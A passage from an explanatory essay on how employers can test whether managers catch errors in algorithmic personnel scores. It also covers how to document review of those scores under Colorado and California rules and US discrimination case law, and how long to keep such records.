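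Green's remedy is compatible with this reply. He proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review and approve the plan. Private employers have no equivalent of this public review, though a union or works council could do something similar. But any employer can produce the justification and evidence. The reply to Green is only convincing if an employer has tested whether its managers catch errors with the time and information they normally have. The employer should fix or drop a tool whose errors they can't catch.

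### A test with planted errors

To run such a test, the insurer could take 40 closed personnel cases, remove the names and give managers the files and a score for each. Thirty of the scores would be sound, and the insurer would plant a realistic error in each of the other ten, such as counting leave as absence or including another employee's files. It would then know which scores managers should reject. The insurer should never plant errors in live decisions, where one that nobody caught could lead to someone losing their job.

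Suppose that the average manager gets these hypothetical results.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores caught, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Sound scores wrongly rejected, out of 30 | 2 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 31 | 28 |
| Overrides, out of 40 | 5 | 16 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 60% | 44% |

Managers caught more than twice as many errors after the course, but their correct decisions fell from 31 (3 + 28) to 28 (7 + 21). Reporting only the first row would hide this drop. A manager who accepted every score without reading anything would have made 30 correct decisions.

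Researchers have a way to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. They calculate

d′ = z(share of wrong scores rejected) − z(share of sound scores rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that someone can't tell wrong scores from sound ones at all. Before training, the managers rejected 30% of the wrong scores and 6.7% of the sound ones, so d′ is −0.52 − (−1.50), or 0.98. Afterwards they rejected 70% and 30%, and d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. The course barely improved their ability to tell the two apart. It mostly made them readier to reject any score.

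Results can also improve without people getting better at recognising bad advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found. The paper tested four ways of presenting an AI's advice, with and without explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data. People relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of decisions with the plainest version and 66.9% with the fullest. The richer versions made people follow the AI more often, which improved the results because the AI was right 75% of the time.

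### Why override rates mislead

In the insurer's test, the override rate rose from 12.5% to 40%, but managers' judgement hardly changed. A company that tracked only the override rate would mistake the rise for a great success, or perhaps for a rejection of the software. Two managers with the same override rate can also get very different results. If 10 of 40 scores are wrong, a manager who overrides four of the wrong ones makes 34 correct decisions, while a manager who overrides four sound ones makes 26. Both have an override rate of 10%.

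Wagner's seventh criterion has the same weakness as the ICO's warning about routine agreement. If the vendor corrects how its scores treat leave, a careful manager will find fewer errors, disagree less often, and look more like someone who approves scores without checking them.

Employers that save managers' provisional assessments can use a better measure, the "switch fraction". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. On its own, it has the same flaw as an override rate, but in a test with planted errors, the employer can calculate it separately for wrong and sound scores. Managers should switch often when a sound score contradicts them and rarely when a wrong one does.

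### Deciding whether the trade is worth it

The course may have reduced harm even if managers made fewer correct decisions afterwards, because one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other. Suppose that accepting a wrong score does three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The harm is then 7 × 3 + 2 = 23 units before training and 3 × 3 + 9 = 18 afterwards, so the course helped. If both mistakes do equal harm, as they roughly do when keeping one person means dismissing another, the total rises from 9 to 12.

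The answer also depends on how often the real tool is wrong. A quarter of the scores in the test were deliberately wrong, because one or two errors would have revealed little. If the insurer's tool is wrong about only one person in ten, managers who behave as they did in the test will make 87 correct decisions out of 100 without the course and 70 with it. Even with wrong acceptances counted three times, the course raises the harm from 27 units to 36. A course that looks worthwhile in training could therefore do damage at work, so the insurer needs to estimate its tool's error rate before it can judge whether the course would help.

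The insurer shouldn't judge individual managers on one test. A manager who catches half of all errors in the long run would catch three or fewer on a ten-error test about 17% of the time, and seven or more equally often. The insurer needs to pool results from many managers, train a randomly chosen half first, and then test everyone on a second set of cases. Otherwise it can't distinguish the effect of the course from the effect of practice at taking the test.

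The test could also vary how long managers get per case. If trained managers catch seven errors with 45 minutes per case but only three with three minutes, more training won't help them in a half-hour meeting about ten people. Managers who know they are being tested probably check more carefully than usual, so even the results at realistic speed are likely to overstate how many errors they catch at work. A third set of cases six months later, without notice, would show how much of the improvement had lasted.

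## What training and decision records prove

An employer that trains its managers usually has a list of who took the course and when. The list can help in court, but it can't show how those managers later decided whom to promote or dismiss. The employer needs a separate record of each decision to show that.

### What to keep from a course

A certificate with a name and a date is weak evidence even of training, because nobody can tell from it what the manager learned. A fuller training record would include:

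- the slides, practice cases and test questions, with a version number
- the date, and how long the manager spent on the course
- the manager's test answers, and what the employer did about the wrong ones
- the dates of any refresher sessions
- the tools the course covered, and which versions of them.

Employers can easily forget to record which version of the tool the training covered. If a manager takes the course in January and the vendor changes how its readiness score treats leave in March, the training no longer matches the tool. The test answers are the most informative part of the record, particularly if the test included planted errors, because they show whether the manager could recognise a bad score at the time. The time spent also matters, since a manager who clicked through an hour-long module in four minutes gets the same certificate as everyone else.

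### A one-page record of a dismissal

Suppose Ruth manages claims handlers in the insurer's Denver office and dismisses one of them, Kevin, for poor performance. Her record could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Dismissal for poor performance, 12 March 2027 |
| Who decided | Ruth, claims manager, with eight years in claims. Can keep or dismiss staff without further approval |
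| Criteria, set 1 March | Serious errors in audited files, response to coaching, and claims closed compared with colleagues on similar files |
| Primary evidence | Audit reports on 40 randomly chosen files, the full file for each of the 11 with a serious error, and notes from eight weeks of coaching |
| Time spent | 40 minutes on the reports and 2 hours 45 minutes on the files, matching the claims system's log |
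| Provisional assessment, saved 3 March at 15:10 | Accuracy poor, volume average, no improvement after coaching. Leaning towards dismissal, fairly sure. Score not yet seen |
| Output, opened 3 March at 15:20 | Score 32, ranked 46th of 50, marked red. Tool version 4.2. Percentiles: volume 10th, accuracy 60th, attendance 50th |
| Disagreement | Kevin handles commercial fire claims, which take about twice as long as most. His volume is average for that work. The tool based his accuracy on only six audits, none with a serious error |
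| Hearing, 9 March | Kevin said a faulty template caused two of the errors. The IT department confirmed it, which leaves nine |
| Reasons | Nine of 40 files contained payments without proof of loss, compared with about four in 40 for colleagues on similar files. Coaching made no difference. Simpler claims need the same check, so moving him would not help |

Ruth and the tool reached the same result for different reasons. The tool marked Kevin down mainly for working slowly, which was unfair, and missed his real weakness. If the insurer corrected his volume to the 50th percentile and his accuracy to the 5th, its formula would give him

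0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 41.

If Ruth had simply followed the score, the company would have had to use a wrong reason to defend a dismissal that was probably justified.

The claims system should add the times automatically, because a manager can type any time into a form. Here the times show that Ruth saved her assessment ten minutes before she opened the score. They don't prove that she hadn't already heard it, since a colleague might have mentioned Kevin's rank, so it is safer to include a question about this on the form. The entry on the hearing shows that Kevin's answer changed something, which an entry such as "employee's comments noted" wouldn't show.

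The last field should contain the employer's reasons for the decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes comments that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed with Colorado's attorney general in October 2026. Thornhill distinguishes the factors that generated an output from an institution's reasons for acting on it. "Low volume" explains Kevin's score, but his employer fired him because he paid claims without proof of loss.

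Thornhill also calls for reasons specific enough to investigate. If an employer tells a job applicant only that it considered "employment information", the applicant has nothing to check. If the employer says its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can question the records, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

### Colorado and California need different proof

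An employer needs evidence about the manager who made a decision to rebut Colorado's presumption that a score influenced it. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned in August that employers might have to preserve evidence of a manager's independent judgement. Ruth's decision record covers most of the five kinds of evidence that Staney quotes from the adopted rules, while a training certificate covers almost none.

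| Evidence against the presumption | Ruth's decision record | Her training certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial information | Yes, it lists the files and what she found | No |
| Enough time for the review | Yes, if the system log agrees | No |
| Authority to conduct her own review | Partly, though a written company policy is better proof | No |
| Relevant expertise | Partly, through her role and experience | Partly, if the course covered claims work as well as the tool |
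| A decision that departed from the output | No, since both pointed to dismissal | No |

If Kevin asks for a human review after his dismissal, training records become much more important, because SB 26-189 requires a trained reviewer. In an August draft that later versions have replaced, the Colorado Department of Law proposed that reviewers learn about accuracy and objectivity in making decisions, about the information the tool considers and its limitations, and enough about the subject to tell when more primary evidence would help.

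The same draft would have required a file on every such review. According to Fisher Phillips, the file would have included the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the available evidence, the result and a written justification. Employers can use that list as a template even if the adopted wording differs.

An employer in California needs both training and decision records to show that the original decision passes the three-part test of human involvement that Zweifel-Keegan describes. Test answers from a course are good evidence that the manager could interpret the output, but only a decision record can show that the manager analysed it. A written policy is better evidence of the manager's authority than either record. A description of the company's usual procedure can't replace a record of the particular decision, as Uber's case in Amsterdam showed.

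### Training as a defence to punitive damages

Training records have a more established use in US discrimination law, as evidence of an employer's good-faith efforts to comply. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), Carole Kolstad lost a promotion to a man and argued that the association had picked him before the formal selection began. The Supreme Court held that a jury can award punitive damages, which punish an employer rather than compensate an employee, if the employer discriminated despite a perceived risk that it was breaking federal law. But an employer isn't liable for punitive damages if a manager's discriminatory decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII.

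An employer can use training records as evidence of those efforts. The efforts don't excuse the discrimination, so the employee can still recover back pay and compensation. Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages combined at $50,000 for the smallest employers it covers and $300,000 for those with more than 500 employees, which limits how much the defence can save. Section 1981, an older civil-rights law, has no such cap on race claims, so the defence can save far more there.

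Courts have repeatedly held that a written policy is not enough. In *EEOC v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1999), a disability case, the Tenth Circuit held that a general policy of equality and respect didn't show that the company had taught its staff what disability law required. In *Romano v. U-Haul* (2000), the First Circuit upheld punitive damages for a woman dismissed because of her sex. The court treated a written anti-discrimination policy as one sign of good faith, but wanted evidence that the company had put it into practice.

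Real training may not protect an employer from punitive damages either. The Fourth Circuit reached opposite results in two promotion cases brought by Black employees. In *Lowery v. Circuit City* (2000), the company had sent every manager to a week-long seminar covering discrimination law. The court still upheld a punitive award because jurors could find from other evidence, including evidence of senior executives' attitudes, that the company's efforts weren't sincere. In *Bryant v. Aiken Regional Medical Centers* (2003), the court threw out a punitive award against a hospital that had a policy, a grievance procedure and diversity training, and monitored the make-up of its departments.

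No court appears to have decided how *Kolstad* applies to training on AI scores. A course that never mentions discrimination would probably do little to support the defence, which depends on whether the employer tried to comply with Title VII. Teaching managers to check whether a score penalises pregnancy leave would be more relevant.

*Kolstad* wouldn't help the insurer if Dana sued over her medical leave, because the Family and Medical Leave Act doesn't provide for punitive damages. The Act normally doubles an employee's lost pay instead, but a court can refuse to double it if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe it was complying. Evidence that Dana's manager had learned how leave affects scores might help show good faith. To show reasonable grounds, the insurer would need a record of what the manager did about Dana's leave.

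### Why the harassment defence is only an analogy

Employers are often more familiar with the defence the Supreme Court set out in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998). An employer can escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures the employer offered. Many companies began training their staff on harassment partly so they could prove they had taken that care.

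An employer can't count on the same protection for a promotion or termination decision that relied on a score. The defence isn't available when the harassment ends in a "tangible employment action", such as dismissal or a refusal to promote. The court reasoned that a supervisor who dismisses someone is using power that only the company can give, so the company is liable for it.

### How long to keep the records

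| Rule | What employers must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | 3 years after the decision |
| California civil-rights regulations | Personnel records and data from automated decision systems | 4 years after the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| Federal discrimination rules | Personnel records, including those on promotion, layoff and termination | 1 year for private employers, 2 for state and local governments |
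| Family and Medical Leave Act | Leave records, including dates | 3 years |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Logs that a high-risk tool generates, if the employer controls them | 6 months |

Littler notes that Colorado's examples of records to keep are tool version identifiers, change logs and documents about changes made to reduce risk. They don't include a manager's reasons. The duty to keep records also applies only to tools that materially influence a decision. An employer might keep nothing because it believes its managers decided independently, but it would then struggle to rebut the presumption that the score mattered.

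The federal minimum retention period is shorter than some time limits for suing. Employees can generally bring race claims under Section 1981 for up to four years, long after an employer could have lawfully deleted the file. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. Employers must also preserve evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

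Employers should keep training records for as long as the records of the decisions they support. If a manager takes a course in January 2027 and dismisses someone in California in December 2029, the employer must keep the decision record until December 2033 and should keep the 2027 course materials until then too. In Europe, however, privacy law forbids employers to keep personal data for longer than they need it, so a company there must choose a retention period it can justify.

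An employer that throws records away can lose a case it might have won. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a man who had applied for a teaching job claimed sex discrimination, and the school had discarded its interviewers' notes and ballots. The Second Circuit held that breaking a federal retention rule can justify letting a jury infer that the missing papers would have hurt the employer's case. Since 2015, federal courts have been able to tell jurors to draw that inference about missing electronic records only if the employer deleted them on purpose to keep them from the other side.

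### When records help the employee

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, so Kevin's lawyer would almost certainly get Ruth's record, the system logs and the course materials. Employees may also get some of this without suing. The August and October drafts of the Colorado rules treated a person's rank and score as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to figure out how a company's model works. In the EU and Britain, an employee can ask for a copy of their personal data, which can include a manager's written opinion of them.

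An employer's comments on proposed regulation can also become evidence. Fisher Phillips warned its clients that comments on Colorado's rules would be public, so a plaintiff could quote an employer's account of how often its reviewers override a tool.

**Short reviews.** Logs can show that a review took seconds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to internal records. Cigna disputed the article and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A company whose managers sign off layoffs at that speed would find it hard to argue that they considered anything but the list. Logs can also understate review time if a manager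 reads printed files, or overstate it if a manager leaves a screen open over lunch. Ruth's form should therefore have room for work done away from the system.

**Reasons written later.** If Ruth writes her reasons only after Kevin complains, his lawyer will argue that she made them up to defend the decision. She can add to the record later if she dates the addition and leaves the original intact. An employer also can't justify a dismissal with something it discovered afterwards. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed an employee and learned only during her lawsuit that she had copied confidential papers while working there. The Supreme Court held that the discovery couldn't excuse the dismissal, though it could reduce what she recovered.

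Having a chatbot write the reasons creates a similar problem. If ten dismissal records contain nearly the same polished paragraph, jurors may doubt that anyone considered each employee separately.

Training records can also count against an employer. In *Lowery*, jurors could infer from the seminar that Circuit City's managers knew the law when they refused the promotion. They could infer the same about a manager who passed a test on medical leave and then ignored Dana's operation. And if an employer's records show that managers missed seven of ten planted errors and it still let them decide, it can't easily claim that it thought its safeguard worked.

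Employers also take a legal risk if they decide it is safer not to train or test anyone. In *Mathis v. Phillips Chevrolet* (2001), a general manager who hired salespeople said he hadn't known that age discrimination was illegal. The Seventh Circuit called leaving such managers ignorant of the basic law an "extraordinary mistake", which a jury could treat as reckless indifference.

### What legal privilege covers

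In the US, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) confirmed that these can include what employees tell the company's lawyers, but that the underlying facts aren't protected. If Ruth asks the company's lawyer whether dismissing Kevin is risky, her question and the answer are probably privileged, but she would still have to answer questions under oath about the errors in Kevin's files.

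A decision record is an ordinary business document, so it usually isn't privileged. Sending a copy to a lawyer or typing "privileged" at the top doesn't change that. A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but that rule doesn't normally cover a form that managers complete for every dismissal.

An employer can better protect a statistical check of a planned layoff from disclosure if its lawyers order the check to give legal advice. But it generally can't keep the check secret and also rely on it in court. If it uses its testing or its lawyers' advice to show good faith, it may have to disclose the rest of the work on the same subject, including unfavorable results. Likewise, a company that uses a training course to defend itself under *Kolstad* should expect the other side to examine all the course materials.

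Legal advice is therefore best kept out of the decision record. Ruth can write "checked leave dates with payroll" because that is a fact, but the lawyer's opinion of how a jury might see those dates belongs in a separate message.

### Too much paper, or only paper

Employers complain that all this takes time. If a one-page record takes 15 minutes to write, recording assessments for all fifty people in Dana's department would take 12.5 hours, on top of the 37.5 hours for the assessments. Seyfarth expected compliance with Colorado's August draft to involve staff from personnel, risk, data governance, security and vendor management. Littler suggests that a tool may not be worth its cost for many employers if they must set up a parallel process for human review.

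Crenshaw objects that the presumption in the October draft "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because it would still have applied to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same result as the tool. The attorney general then removed the condition that the outcome match the score, so employers need records of more decisions than before.

The complaint about time is fair for small decisions, and a company could reasonably use a shorter form for a written warning. It is weaker for dismissals. Most of the work in Ruth's case was reading the files, so an employer that skipped that to save money would be cutting the review itself rather than the paperwork. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision, although companies tracked how fast recruiters worked.

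Workers and their advocates have the opposite worry, that employers will complete the forms perfectly without changing their practices. Research on discrimination law supports this worry. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated an employer's policies and procedures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked. Judges could defer to a complete decision record in the same way, even though a manager who has already chosen to follow the score can fill in every field.

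The effect of writing down reasons for a decision seems to depend on when people learn that they will have to give them. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this and found that people thought more self-critically if they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it to someone whose views they didn't know and who cared about how they reached it. People who found out afterwards mostly looked for ways to defend what they had already decided. This favours Ruth's practice of saving her assessment, knowing that someone may check it, before she sees the score.

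An employer can make a false record harder to write by comparing the times on the form with the system's logs. It can also pick some records at random and ask the manager to explain the evidence without notes, and give the employee the reasons while there is still time to correct them. Kevin knew about the faulty template, which nobody would have found by auditing the form alone.
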